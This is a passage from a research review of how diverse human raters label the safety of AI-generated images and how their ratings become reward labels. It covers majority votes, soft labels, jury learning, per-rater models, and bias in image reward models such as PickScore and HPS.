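A false-negative rate doesn't count safe pictures flagged by mistake. Software that flagged everything would have a rate of 0%, while software that flagged 24% of pictures at random would miss about 76% of the unsafe ones. The high rates for bias therefore partly reflect how rarely the substitutes flag bias.

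Rastogi and colleagues suggest that recognising bias takes more knowledge of context and culture than recognising nudity or violence. The way they chose the pairs may also have increased the policy raters' misses, but it can't easily explain why both classifiers missed bias too, since neither was used in the selection.

Rastogi and colleagues reported in 2024 that 25% of the images were safe according to policy raters but unsafe according to the diverse pool. They don't state which plurality score counted as unsafe for this figure. Policy raters also flagged some images that the diverse pool considered safe, mostly violent ones.

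In DICES, a set of text conversations with a chatbot, experts leaned more towards "unsafe" than the crowd did. Rastogi and colleagues don't explain this reversal. It may come from the medium or from differences in the items and raters.

### Whether diversity explains the gap

The plurality score merges all 30 demographic groups into one answer, so these comparisons show that policy raters and a crowd differ, but not whether the crowd's diversity caused the difference. Thirty-two untrained people from a single group might have flagged many of the same pictures.

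In DIVE's five-rater simulation, drawing all five raters from one ethnic group changed the labels of about 4% to 6% of the bias pairs, far below the 25% gap between the policy raters and the diverse pool. The two figures use different rules for combining scores, so the comparison is rough. Still, whether raters give their own opinion or apply a policy may matter more than who they are. An ordinary crowd might then be a better cheap substitute than any the researchers tested, although it would still miss stereotypes that only some groups recognise.

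Policy raters also agreed with some ethnic groups more than others. They were most likely to agree that a bias pair should be flagged when Black crowd raters had flagged it. But when a group gave a violent picture a plurality score of 3 or 4, policy raters were least likely to agree if the group was Black. On sexual pictures, they agreed least with Latinx raters. Each ethnic group's plurality score came from only about six people per picture, so some of these differences may be noise.

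### A gap in the policy or a deliberate choice

A company may deliberately leave mild stereotypes out of its policy because a rule strict enough to catch the picture of the "beautiful secretary" might also block many ordinary pictures of women at work. In that case, policy raters who passed the picture applied the policy correctly, and the "false negative" means only that the crowd disagreed with the policy.

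Rastogi and colleagues call their result a sign of "potential gaps in policy". To find out whether the gaps are intentional, someone would have to compare the missed pictures with the written rules and ask the company which omissions it intended. More training would help if raters had overlooked a rule, but not if the rule didn't exist.

The policy raters' backgrounds are another possible explanation, but the researchers have no demographic data on them. If these raters had similar backgrounds, a more varied team might recognise more stereotypes under the same policy. Researchers could test this by training a random half of a diverse pool to apply the policy and asking the other half for their own opinions. Differences between the halves would show the effect of the policy and training, while differences between demographic groups within the trained half would show how much background still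 affects the labels.

### Telling a model whose view to give

A developer can ask a general-purpose model to answer as a young Black woman and then as an older White man, instead of applying a single policy. In 2025, Rastogi and colleagues tried this with a small, 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma that reads text and images. They prompted it separately for each of DIVE's 30 groups and compared its scores with that group's ratings.

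They measured the match with Kendall's tau, which is based on whether the model and the people agree on which picture in each possible pair is more harmful. Leaving aside an adjustment for ties, tau is the share of pairs on which the two agree minus the share on which they disagree. A tau of 0.23 would mean that the two agreed on 61.5% of pairs, and a tau of 0.024 that they agreed on 51.2%, barely better than guessing.

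Those were Gemma's average results with and without the demographic information. The table shows the averages for each ethnic group.

| Raters | No demographics | Demographics | Demographics and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.009 | 0.217 | 0.209 |
| East Asian | 0.033 | 0.225 | 0.210 |
| Latinx | 0.019 | 0.247 | 0.252 |
| South Asian | 0.032 | 0.240 | 0.252 |
| White | 0.029 | 0.235 | 0.236 |

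The correlation rose by a similar amount (0.19 to 0.23) for every gender, age band and ethnic group. This could mean that Gemma has some information about each group, but a longer prompt that made Gemma better at judging harm in general would also produce similar increases.

The prompts differed in more than demographics. Both asked for a score from 0 to 4, but only the demographic prompt explained that 0 meant safe and 4 meant very unsafe. Without that explanation, Gemma may have used the scale inconsistently, which would push the correlation towards zero. The researchers also recorded −1 when a reply contained no readable score. If Gemma more often failed to score the most harmful pictures under the shorter prompt, those pictures would have ranked as the safest.

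To test whether naming the right group matters, researchers could compare the scores Gemma gave when prompted to answer as an older White man with the ratings of young Black women. If the correlation stayed near 0.23, naming the right group would have added nothing. The published analysis doesn't include this comparison, though it would need no new ratings or answers from Gemma. A prompt that explained the scale but named no group would show how much of the rise in correlation came from the explanation.

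The value of 0.23 is also better than it looks. Each of the 30 groups typically had one rater per picture, and raters in DIVE agree only weakly (alpha = 0.24). By a standard formula, even a perfect prediction of a group's average would correlate with one member's scores at only about 0.49, or a tau of roughly 0.3 if scores follow a bell curve. Gemma may therefore be a reasonable judge of what people in general find harmful, but it doesn't replace a pool recruited to show how groups differ.

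Adding example ratings to the prompt made little difference on average. The examples included the text of other prompts and their scores, such as 3 for "a tea farmer", but not the pictures, so Gemma had no information about what the raters had objected to.

### Tests of larger models

Larger models may do better, at least with text. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models could predict the spread of people's answers to multiple-choice questions from 20 datasets, including opinion surveys and moral dilemmas. A score of 100 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means no improvement on assuming that every answer is equally common. For example, if 70% of a group answers "unsafe" and 30% answers "safe", predicting 58% and 42% scores 40, because it is two-fifths of the way from an even split to the true one.

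The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.8. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma that had not been trained to follow instructions scored −0.65, slightly worse than assuming an even split. Scores generally rose with model size, so Gemma's results on DIVE probably understate what larger models can do.

But the models had particular trouble predicting the answers of specific demographic groups, especially religious and ideological ones. Training models to follow instructions improved their predictions on questions where people mostly agreed and worsened them on questions where people were divided. Most of DIVE's pictures divide people. Hu and colleagues did not test combinations of traits, such as being young and female, because their datasets had too few people with each.

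High consistency can make a model look like a better substitute for a diverse pool than it is. In *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?*, Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) had three older models, including GPT-4o, rate the safety of text prompts while taking account of a stated gender, ethnicity, age and education. The paper reports high reliability for GPT-4o (0.87, where 1 is perfect) and low sensitivity to demographics (0.12), and presents both as strengths. But a model that ignored the demographic information would also be consistent and insensitive to it. A substitute for a diverse pool should give different ratings for different groups wherever those groups differ.

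In 2026, Saakyan and colleagues compared models' answers with people's on three sets of text: DICES-990, a larger set of chatbot conversations, and the D3 and CREHate collections of offensive or hateful posts. Four models predicted whether people in each cultural quadrant would find an item unsafe. The researchers trained two small models on part of the data and gave the other two, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, a written description of each quadrant's values.

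The researchers scored the predictions with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines two shares: how many of the model's "unsafe" answers are right, and how many of the unsafe items it finds. Always answering "unsafe" gives an F1 of

$$\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

where $p$ is the share of items that really are unsafe. If 60% are unsafe, this strategy scores 0.75 without any knowledge of culture.

The models beat that strategy on DICES-990 and CREHate, but not consistently on D3, the only one of the three sets with ratings from all four quadrants. For two of D3's quadrants (secular-survival and traditional-self-expression), no model clearly did better than always answering "unsafe". The labels may be part of the reason, because a quadrant's label can depend on as few as three people. Saakyan and colleagues expect the task to be at least as hard with pictures, but they didn't test this.

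### Choosing which items people should review

A model that can't predict each group's ratings may still predict which items the groups will disagree on, so that a developer can send those items to a diverse pool. Saakyan and colleagues trained two small models to distinguish D3's 485 culturally sensitive items, which only one quadrant found unsafe, from 485 items that every quadrant found safe. The better one, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma, reached an F1 of 0.72. Always answering "sensitive" would score 0.67 on this balanced set, so the improvement is small, and only just statistically significant (p = 0.044).

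Even a small improvement could save money. Suppose the model catches 73% of sensitive items and wrongly flags 30% of the others, which gives an F1 of about 0.72 on the balanced set. In D3 as a whole, about 11% of items are sensitive. Out of 1,000 D3 items, the model would flag about 347, including 80 of the 110 sensitive ones. Choosing 347 at random would find only about 38. If raters labeled only the flagged items, the developer would pay for about a third of the ratings but miss 30 sensitive items.

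That estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the other items all resemble the ones everyone found safe. D3 also contains many items that every quadrant found unsafe, and the models never had to distinguish these from the sensitive ones. Models trained to find sensitive items also identified the unanimously unsafe ones better than chance, so they may have partly learned to detect harm rather than disagreement. A developer could first use an ordinary classifier to remove the obviously unsafe items.

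Models trained on D3 also could not reliably find sensitive items in unfamiliar datasets, CREHate and DICES-990. A developer who wanted to use this method on generated images would probably have to pay a diverse pool to rate many of them before a model could help choose the rest.

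## Majority votes and averages as reward labels

After a diverse pool has rated a picture, the developer still has to turn the ratings into a reward label, usually by majority vote or averaging. Simple arithmetic shows how these rules treat a group that sees harm where most others do not.

### One picture, several pools

Suppose a group makes up 20% of a rater pool, as each ethnic group roughly does in DIVE. If 80% of its members and 30% of everyone else would call a certain picture unsafe, the share across the whole pool is

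$$0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.40$$

A vote of the whole pool therefore labels the picture safe.

With only five raters, the label depends on who they are. A majority votes "unsafe" 32% of the time when the five are picked at random from the whole pool, 94% of the time when all five belong to the group, and 16% of the time when none do. A random five includes no group members 33% of the time ($0.8^5$) and a majority of group members only 6% of the time.

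Hiring more raters makes the label more stable but doesn't help the group. The chance of an "unsafe" label falls from 32% with five random raters to about 13% with 31 and 2% with 101, because a larger sample is less likely to contain, by chance, a majority who share the group's view.

Recruiting more of the group's members does help it:

| Group's share of the pool | Whole pool saying "unsafe" | Chance that five random raters vote "unsafe" |
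|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 16% |
| 10% | 35% | 24% |
| 20% | 40% | 32% |
| 40% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 68% |

Once the group's share passes 40%, the whole pool's verdict changes from safe to unsafe, although nobody has changed their mind.

The developer could also require fewer votes. The next table compares the disputed picture with a harmless one that 10% of people in every group call unsafe, whether by mistake or because of an unusual view.

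| "Unsafe" votes needed out of five | Disputed picture flagged | Harmless picture flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 41% |
| 2 | 66% | 8% |
| 3 | 32% | 1% |
| 4 | 9% | Under 0.1% |

Suppose a collection has 50 disputed pictures and 1,000 harmless ones. Requiring three votes flags about 16 disputed pictures and 9 harmless ones, while requiring two flags about 33 disputed pictures and 81 harmless ones. The lower threshold catches about twice as many disputed pictures, but most of the pictures it flags are harmless.

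### The case for a majority vote

A majority vote helps avoid needless blocking and removes most careless errors. If each rater makes a careless error 10% of the time, the majority of five is wrong less than 1% of the time. This works only when the raters' errors are independent. Voting doesn't correct the label if all five lack the local knowledge to recognise an insult, as may have happened with Adversarial Nibbler's policy raters.

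A vote is also easy to audit, since anyone with the five answers can recompute the label. Nobody has to sort raters by ethnicity or decide which groups deserve extra weight. Every rater counts equally, but that doesn't make the vote fair to everyone who will see the pictures, because the developer chose the raters.

A minority's objection isn't always a good reason to block a picture. If 20% of raters object to pictures of two men holding hands, a majority vote keeps those pictures available. But in a pool where most raters object, a majority vote would block them.

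### The case against it

The first objection is that the result depends on who is recruited, and a few individuals can matter as much as a group. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and had three native speakers of each dialect label them as sexist or not. One of the three Moroccan raters called 33% of the comments sexist and another 55%, though all the raters did well on test items with clear answers. Replacing the lenient rater with a second strict one could change many labels.

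The second objection is that a majority vote hides disagreement, since a picture with a 3–2 vote gets the same label as one with a 5–0 vote. The Arabic raters split on 34% of the comments. Models trained on the majority labels, and an OpenAI model that received only a prompt, gave answers that differed from the majority label on 30% to 45% of the split comments and 9% to 23% of the unanimous ones. Because there were only two possible answers, every such answer on a split comment matched the outvoted rater's.

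Votes on more than two options can also fail to produce a label. In the EXIST memes, six raters judged whether each meme was directly sexist, condemned sexism or wasn't sexist. Munisamy, Raguveer and Kuila (2026) report in *BioSentinel at EXIST 2026* that 835 of the 3,984 training memes have no official majority label for this question. If two raters choose each option, the vote is a tie even though four of the six consider the meme sexist in some sense.

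Some developers go further and discard contested items. For *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) had 9 to 19 people choose the better of two pictures made from the same prompt. They used a newly labelled pair to train their reward model only if the raters' "confidence" was at least 95%. If "confidence" means the share of raters who chose the same picture, a single dissenter would exclude a pair, since even 18 out of 19 is only 94.7%.

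Suppose a fifth of the raters belong to a group that prefers one picture, and everyone else prefers the other. Nine random raters would be unanimous only about 13% of the time, and 19 raters about 1% of the time. Keeping only unanimous pairs would therefore remove most such pairs from the training data, and nearly all the rest would be labeled with the larger group's preference. These raters judged beauty and match to the prompt, not safety, but the same filter on safety labels would remove the pictures that groups disagree about.

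### Averages and soft labels

An average changes more gradually than a majority vote. When the group's share of the pool rises from 20% to 40%, the average of the yes-or-no answers rises from 0.40 to 0.50. The average still depends on who is recruited, and on a scale with more than two points, it can also hide how the scores are spread. On DIVE's scale from 0 to 4, five scores of 2 have the same average as 0, 0, 2, 4 and 4.

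A soft label keeps the share of raters who chose each answer, so it distinguishes these two cases. With only two possible answers, it is the same number as the average. Suppose two of five raters call a picture unsafe, so the soft label $s$ is 0.4. If the model predicts "unsafe" with probability $q$, the usual training loss is the cross-entropy:

$$L = -\left[s \ln q + (1-s)\ln(1-q)\right]$$

For a prediction of 0.1, the loss is $-(0.4 \ln 0.1 + 0.6 \ln 0.9)$, or 0.98. The table compares the losses with those from the majority label "safe", for which $s$ is 0.

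| Predicted probability of "unsafe" | Loss with soft label 0.4 | Loss with label "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.85 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.92 |

As with squared error, the best prediction is 0.4 for the soft label and zero for the majority label. The soft label's loss never falls below 0.67 on this picture, because even with a perfect prediction we can't tell which rater will object. Some researchers subtract this minimum to get the KL divergence, which has the same best prediction.

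A soft label affects the finished system only if later steps use the fraction itself. If the reward is $1-q$, a generator trained to increase its reward will tend to avoid this picture in favour of one that nobody considers unsafe. But a filter that blocks pictures only when $q$ is above 0.5 will let this picture through, as a majority vote would. Soft labels from five raters are also noisy. If 40% of a pool would call a picture unsafe, the chance that exactly two of five randomly chosen raters will do so is only 35%.

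A soft label also doesn't record who disagreed. The pool in the first example produces 0.4 because most of one group objects and most other people don't. A pool in which 40% of every group objects also produces 0.4, and so does one in which slightly fewer people object but careless clicking adds a few "unsafe" answers. A developer might want to protect the group in the first case, accept ordinary differences of taste in the second and replace some raters in the third, but can't tell from the label which case applies.

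### Results on memes and Arabic comments

Soft labels make models better at predicting the spread of raters' answers, but not necessarily at choosing the most common one. Munisamy and colleagues trained a language model on the captions of EXIST memes to predict the three answers about intention. On one set of 598 memes, training on soft labels scored 0.31 for matching the share of raters who chose each answer, compared with 0.14 for majority labels (higher is better). Majority labels gave a higher F1 on the official labels (0.35 against 0.29). Combining the two losses scored 0.32 for matching the shares and 0.35 on F1.

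The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because training on majority labels also left out memes without a majority label and gave extra weight to the rare memes that condemn sexism. That weighting could improve F1, which counts the three answers equally, while distorting the predicted shares. The researchers also ran each version on only one split of the data.

Fasulo and colleagues used both the picture and the caption, and trained only on the raters' shares. Their best entries in the 2026 competition ranked higher for predicting shares than for choosing a single answer:

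| Task | Rank for predicted shares | Rank for single answers |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a meme is sexist | 4th | 14th |
| Intention | 4th | 12th |
| Type of sexism | 1st | 8th |

They didn't train a version on majority labels, so the ranks don't show that soft labels caused this difference. They also used a fixed cut-off of 0.5 for single answers. More entries competed on single answers, with 187 in the intention task compared with 118 for predicted shares.

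Bazaid and Zubiaga provide a better comparison because they trained the same two Arabic language models on both kinds of label and checked the results for split and unanimous comments separately. They defined distance as twice the difference between the predicted share and the raters' share. Across eight combinations of model and test set, soft labels reduced this distance on split comments in seven and increased it on unanimous comments in six.

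Soft labels would produce this pattern if they simply made predictions less extreme. Suppose a model trained on majority labels gives a comment a 0.90 probability of being sexist, and one trained on soft labels gives it 0.75. If two of three raters called the comment sexist, the distance falls from 0.47 to 0.17. If all three did, it rises from 0.20 to 0.50.

The models learned little about which comments people would dispute. When Bazaid and Zubiaga compared a split comment with a unanimous one, the models trained on soft labels were less certain about the split one 60% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 59% to 60% for a much simpler model based on word frequencies. Averaged over the two models and three dialects, soft labels reduced the distance only from 0.51 to 0.49 and barely changed the quality of yes-or-no decisions.

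None of these experiments trained a reward model for pictures. If the Arabic result also held for pictures, soft labels would make a reward model more cautious about disputed pictures but weaken its penalty for pictures that everyone considers unsafe. That tradeoff might suit a developer worried about stereotypes better than one worried mainly about obvious gore.

### Bias in image reward models

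Existing image reward models already treat groups differently, but the groups are those of the people shown in the images, not necessarily those of the raters. An image model typically turns random noise into a picture. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) left several image models unchanged and adjusted the noise in small steps to raise the score from a reward model.

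The pictures became more sexual with PickScore, a reward model trained on the choices of anonymous website users. The share that an automatic checker flagged as unsuitable for work rose by 19 percentage points for pictures of women and 7 points for pictures of men. The prompts described ordinary scenes, such as a person riding a bike.

In another test, the researchers used prompts that didn't mention race or gender, such as a request for a photo of a doctor working in a hospital. They searched for noise that would produce, for example, a Black female doctor, then raised the image's score. When the score came from HPS (from the same series as HPSv3), software then classified 89% of the people who had not been White as White. The figure was 76% with ImageReward and 36% with CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches a text.

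When the researchers lowered the score instead of raising it, more of the non-White people kept their apparent race. This makes the result hard to explain by drift alone, though noise chosen to produce an unusual picture might drift back to the image model's default whatever the reward. HPS and ImageReward also ranked White people highest in sets of similar photos, even for negative descriptions such as "dishonest". A weakness of the study is that software based on CLIP, one of the models under test, judged race and gender in the noise experiment.

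These results show that the scores are biased, since a measure of picture quality shouldn't change a doctor's race, but not that the raters' demographics caused the bias. PickScore and HPS were built on CLIP, which also shifted people towards White even though it learned from pictures and captions without any preference ratings. Abdel Magid and colleagues also list biased prompts, biased generated pictures and the training method as possible causes. PickScore's users chose between pictures they had requested themselves, so sexual requests could have taught it to reward nudity even if women and men had made identical choices.

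To test the effect of raters' gender, researchers could have women and men rate the same pictures, train one copy of a reward model on each set of ratings, and repeat the noise experiment. They would also need to train two copies on ratings from random halves of the raters, to measure how much two reward models differ by chance.

### What datasets disclose about their raters

Outsiders can't easily investigate the raters' influence without knowing who the raters were. Ma and colleagues write in their limitations section that they did not collect or use information about raters' ethnicity, age, professional expertise or cultural background, but elsewhere the paper describes 56% of the raters as female and 89% as aged 18 to 40. Their table comparing six preference datasets gives the number of raters per picture for only two and has no column for demographics.

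About a third of HPSv3's 1.5 million training pairs come from Pick-a-Pic, the website data used to train PickScore, or from users of the image service Midjourney. The label for each of these pairs is a user's own choice, not a panel vote.

The paid raters first had to agree with a group of 20 professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Someone who usually agreed with the artists on 80% of pairs would have about a 63% chance of passing, while someone who agreed on 70% would have only a 24% chance. If a group's taste differed even modestly from the artists', the test would exclude many of its members before any vote. Ma and colleagues treat their raters' higher agreement (76.5%, against 59.9% in an earlier dataset) as a sign of quality, but this selection could also produce it.

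Papers that describe their raters sometimes reveal a narrow or uneven pool. *SIPO* (2025), which presents a training method for image models, had six men and six women compare outputs. All were aged 21 to 25 and held or were studying for a bachelor's degree. These raters evaluated finished models and did not supply reward labels. For CulturalFrames, Nayak and colleagues list raters' average age and gender by country. Men make up 78% of the raters listed for Chile but 32% for China, so a difference in ratings between the two countries could partly reflect gender.

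Incomplete reporting is also common in language research. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 labelling tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. Papers reported how they recruited raters for 90% of the tasks, but gave information on training for only 19% and on language proficiency for 24%. They often left out demographics, which the researchers recommend reporting for subjective tasks. Papers that used raters to evaluate models gave less detail than those that used them to build datasets.

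## Predicting labels for each group or each rater

A soft label of 0.4 doesn't show who objected to a picture. If a developer keeps each answer with information about the rater, a model can learn to predict how particular people or members of particular groups would answer. After training, the developer can choose whose predicted answers to use, though turning them into a reward is a separate problem.

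### One output for each rater

In *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran give every rater a separate output in one shared model. They worked with text, but for pictures the design would work like this:

1. A shared encoder turns the prompt and picture into a list of numbers.
2. A small output layer for each rater turns that list into the probability of each answer that rater could give.
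3. Training compares each output with the rater's real answer and skips raters who didn't see the item.

If $R_x$ is the set of raters who saw item $x$, and $p_r(y_{x,r} \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to rater $r$'s actual answer, a standard loss is

$$L = -\sum_x \sum_{r \in R_x} \ln p_r(y_{x,r} \mid x)$$

Suppose three of 100 raters saw a picture, and the model gave their actual answers probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. The outputs for those three raters add 1.43 to the loss, and the outputs for the other 97 add nothing.

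The encoder learns from every rating, while each output layer learns from one person's ratings. This avoids a problem with majority votes, which can give two nearly identical items different labels because different people rated them. The developer can still count the predicted votes to get a majority label. But the model has no output for anyone whose ratings aren't in the training data.

### The rater's description as an input

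A model can also have a single output and receive a description of the rater along with the item. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) puts a line such as "hispanic/latino, 40 to 44 years old, a woman, a college degree" before each text and trains Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, to predict that person's answer. The model outputs a probability for each point on the rating scale, and the usual loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability given to the real answer.

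A developer can change the description of the rater to predict labels for any combination of traits, including one that no rater had. Replacing the description with a number unique to each rater makes the model predict each individual's labels instead.

### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that predicts how toxic a particular rater will find an online comment, on a scale from 0 to 4. The model receives the comment, the rater's identity and the rater's groups, each as an embedding, which is a list of numbers that the model adjusts during training. Training minimises the average squared error of the predicted scores. The network resembles software that predicts how much a customer will like a film, and Gordon and colleagues note that an image encoder could replace the text encoder.

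The user then specifies the makeup of a 12-person jury, for example six women and six men. The system draws real raters who fit those seats, predicts each one's score and averages the 12 predictions. It does this 100 times and uses the median of the 100 averages as the verdict. In the experiments, a verdict of 1 or more counted as toxic.

One picture in DIVE shows how much the seats can matter. Wang and colleagues report a prompt-image pair involving the n-word that every Black rater labelled safe and every other rater labelled unsafe. Suppose a trained model predicts a score of 0.3 for each Black rater and 2.7 for everyone else:

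| | Black jurors | Other jurors | Average score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jury close to DIVE's mix | 2 | 10 | 2.3 | Unsafe |
| Mostly Black jury | 9 | 3 | 0.9 | Safe |

With eight Black jurors, the average would be 1.1 and the picture would still be labelled unsafe. If the jurors voted instead, seven Black jurors would be enough for an unsafe verdict. Gordon and colleagues' software can search for the smallest change of jurors that would reverse a verdict. Here, that change is replacing seven members of the first jury.

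Real predictions would vary from juror to juror, so juries with the same composition could reach different verdicts. The system therefore also shows how many of the 100 juries agreed.

Adding Black jurors would make the verdict on this picture more lenient, although a developer might expect a stricter one because Black raters gave the highest average harm scores in DIVE.

### Evidence from text

No published model seems to learn from raters' identities in DIVE or the EXIST memes. Fasulo and colleagues and Arcos and colleagues trained on the EXIST raters' combined answers, and Rastogi and colleagues left training on DIVE to later work. All the results below come from studies of text.

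Gordon and colleagues trained their model on 107,620 social media comments. Five people from a pool of 17,280 raters had rated each comment, and most raters had rated only 20 comments. The table shows how far, on average, predictions were from individual raters' scores on new comments.

| Information about the rater | Average error (0–4 scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| Groups only | 0.81 |
| Groups and identity | 0.61 |

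About a third of the total improvement came from knowing the rater's groups. The full model also reduced the gap in error between groups. Adding information about raters lowered the average error from 1.12 to 0.65 for Black raters and from 0.83 to 0.62 for Asian raters.

The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries and analysed 16 of the results. The share of non-White people on these juries was 2.9 times their share in the original data, which was 74% White. On average, the juries' verdicts differed from an ordinary classifier's on 13.6% of comments. But the classifier was also a different and less accurate model, so some of those differences may not be due to who was on the jury. Using the same model to compare the chosen juries with juries that matched the original mix of raters would isolate that effect.

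Orlikowski and colleagues tested more directly what a model learns from raters' demographics. They combined five datasets on intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and chatbot safety, with 147,297 ratings from 2,614 Americans. They trained versions of Llama on four kinds of input: the text alone; the text with the rater's age, gender, race and education; the text with a number identifying the rater; and all of these together.

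Demographics improved predictions of how familiar raters would label new texts, but raters' ID numbers improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID numbers made little further difference. The versions with ID numbers also came closer to the actual spread of answers on texts that raters disagreed about.

The researchers then tested the models on raters who were not in the training data. For these raters, adding demographics gave almost no improvement over using the text alone. A rater number can't help with a new person, but demographics should have helped if the model had learned how groups such as older women tend to answer.

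Most of the earlier improvement seems to have come from recognising individual raters. Predictions improved most for raters with a unique combination of traits, and did not improve consistently for those with common combinations. If only one rater is a Black man aged 35 to 39 who left education after high school, those traits identify him. Orlikowski and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that people with rare profiles have had experiences that affect their answers more. That alone would not explain why demographics did not improve predictions for new raters.

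The same problem may affect Gordon and colleagues' groups-only result. They recorded seven traits, enough to identify some individual raters, and tested the model on raters who were also in its training data.

Other studies disagree about whether raters' identity helps predict their labels. Orlikowski and colleagues cite 2023 work by Fleisig and others in which raters' demographics improved predictions, but raters' ID numbers made them worse than using the text alone. ID numbers may help little when each rater has labelled few items.

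Models with a separate output for each rater have had mixed success at identifying the items people dispute. *Dealing with Disagreements* reports that its models matched or beat ordinary ones on seven text tasks, and that their uncertainty followed human disagreement better than standard measures did. Bazaid and Zubiaga used one output per rater for their Arabic comments, and their models kept their overall accuracy but did not reliably identify the disputed comments. Each dialect had only three raters, which gives a model little disagreement to learn from.

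### One rating per group and picture

DIVE has 31,980 ratings of 1,000 prompt-image pairs by 30 groups:

$$\frac{31{,}980}{1{,}000 \times 30} \approx 1.07$$

A group's label for a picture is usually one person's opinion. On average, each group gave 1,066 ratings across 936 of the pairs, so at least 806 of those pairs had only one rating from that group. A model trained to predict how young Black women would rate the secretary picture would typically have only one young Black woman's score to learn from.

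One person's score is a poor estimate of her group's average. Saakyan and colleagues' variance estimates for DIVE imply that one score typically differs from the group's average by about 1.1 points, more than four times the average gap between women's and men's scores.

Pooling ratings reduces this noise. The table shows the typical error for one picture and for a topic with 50 pictures, estimated from the same variances.

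| Estimate | Ratings | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| One of the 30 groups, one picture | 1 | 1.1 |
| One of the 30 groups, one topic | 53 | 0.2 |
| All women, one topic | 800 | 0.05 |

Pooling across pictures assumes that a group reacts similarly to all of them. A trained model requires a weaker assumption, because it can rely mostly on pictures that its encoder represents as similar. But the encoder may represent two pictures as similar because both show a street at night, even though only one contains a symbol that matters to the group.

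Pooling across groups assumes a trait has the same effect in each of them. A model could predict how young Black women would label a topic none of them had rated by adding the effects for women, Black raters and young raters. The prediction would be wrong if age mattered more among Black raters than White raters, as DIVE's agreement figures suggest it might. The model can learn such exceptions, but each one leaves it with fewer ratings to learn from.

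A model that had learned from hundreds of other pictures that Black raters tend to give higher scores would probably predict the same for the picture involving the n-word, where the usual difference reverses. It would need similar examples to learn this exception.

DIVE has an advantage over the datasets that Orlikowski and colleagues used. About 21 raters share each combination of gender, age band and ethnicity, so the three traits cannot identify one person. Researchers could train a model on most of the raters in each group and test it on the rest, with and without demographics as input. If demographics improved its predictions, the improvement would reflect something that raters in the same group share. It would probably be small, because demographics explain little of the variance in DIVE's scores.

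### Objections to using group membership

Inferring one person's view from a group's average is called the ecological fallacy. Women score DIVE's pictures higher on average, but a model that predicts a high score for every woman will be wrong about many of them. To avoid this, Gordon and colleagues predict each rater's labels and show where each juror falls within their group. This works for people in the training data. For a user who has never rated anything, the model has only demographic traits to use, and Orlikowski and colleagues found that predictions based on these traits are barely better than predictions that ignore them.

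A model that predicts one answer per group also treats everyone in the group as the same. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, tried to avoid this when estimating how people in different countries answer survey questions. They had a language model write several points of view for each demographic group, predicted the answers from each and averaged them. Their estimates were 8% to 26% closer to real survey results than those of an earlier method with one answer per broad community. The methods also differed in other ways, so the improvement may not come only from using several viewpoints. And because a language model wrote the viewpoints, they may not vary as real people's do within each group. Jury learning uses differences between real raters instead, but its median verdict still reduces them to one decision.

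Someone also has to decide which groups the jury includes. A jury can include only the traits that a dataset records, so a jury based on DIVE could not reserve a seat for non-binary raters. A developer could also leave out a group on purpose or choose prejudiced jurors. Gordon and colleagues reply that a majority vote already favours whoever is most numerous in the data, without anyone having to defend that choice. They propose publishing each jury's composition and letting outsiders test alternatives. They warn that a company could use the jury to avoid blame, and argue that the company should remain responsible for the decisions.

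*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) avoids preset groups by clustering raters who tend to agree and predicting labels for each cluster. On several text datasets, this worked better than majority labels or separate models for individual raters, and it needed fewer models. But a cluster may contain people who share a moral view, people who are lenient, or people who clicked carelessly, so a developer would have to study its members before deciding how much weight to give the cluster.

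Finally, these methods require sensitive data. A useful jury might need to include gay raters, but storing raters' sexual orientation creates a risk if the data leaks. Removing names may not protect raters. One dataset that Orlikowski and colleagues used has only one non-binary White rater aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, and anyone who knew that person had taken part could find all their answers. Gordon and colleagues suggest warning raters about this risk and using differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit what a model reveals about any one person. The noise could also hide the rare views the model is supposed to preserve.

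Fleisig and colleagues add that collecting more ratings from minority groups can burden those groups without improving the service they receive. They recommend using methods that need less data and working with communities that want to keep control of their data.

### Learning from a person's own answers

A developer can avoid demographic categories by training a model directly on each person's ratings. Individual embeddings do this by representing each rater as a list of numbers. The simplest version, described in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), also learns a list for each item and predicts the rating from how the two lists combine. It doesn't use demographics, and because it doesn't use the item's content either, it can't predict ratings for a new picture. Jury learning solves this by adding an encoder for the item's content.

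*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) proposes describing each rater with a value profile, a written summary of the values behind their ratings. A language model writes the profile from some of the person's ratings, and a model then uses it to predict their other ratings. A profile might say that the person cares about children's safety but tolerates crude jokes. The rater could read and correct this profile, unlike an embedding.

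Li and colleagues tested value profiles on their text prompts about harm. They had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, predict 50 of each person's ratings from the other 100.

| Information given to GPT-4.1 | Average error (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| The prompt alone | 26.3 |
| 100 examples with everyone's average ratings | 25.4 |
| A value profile of the person | 23.3 |
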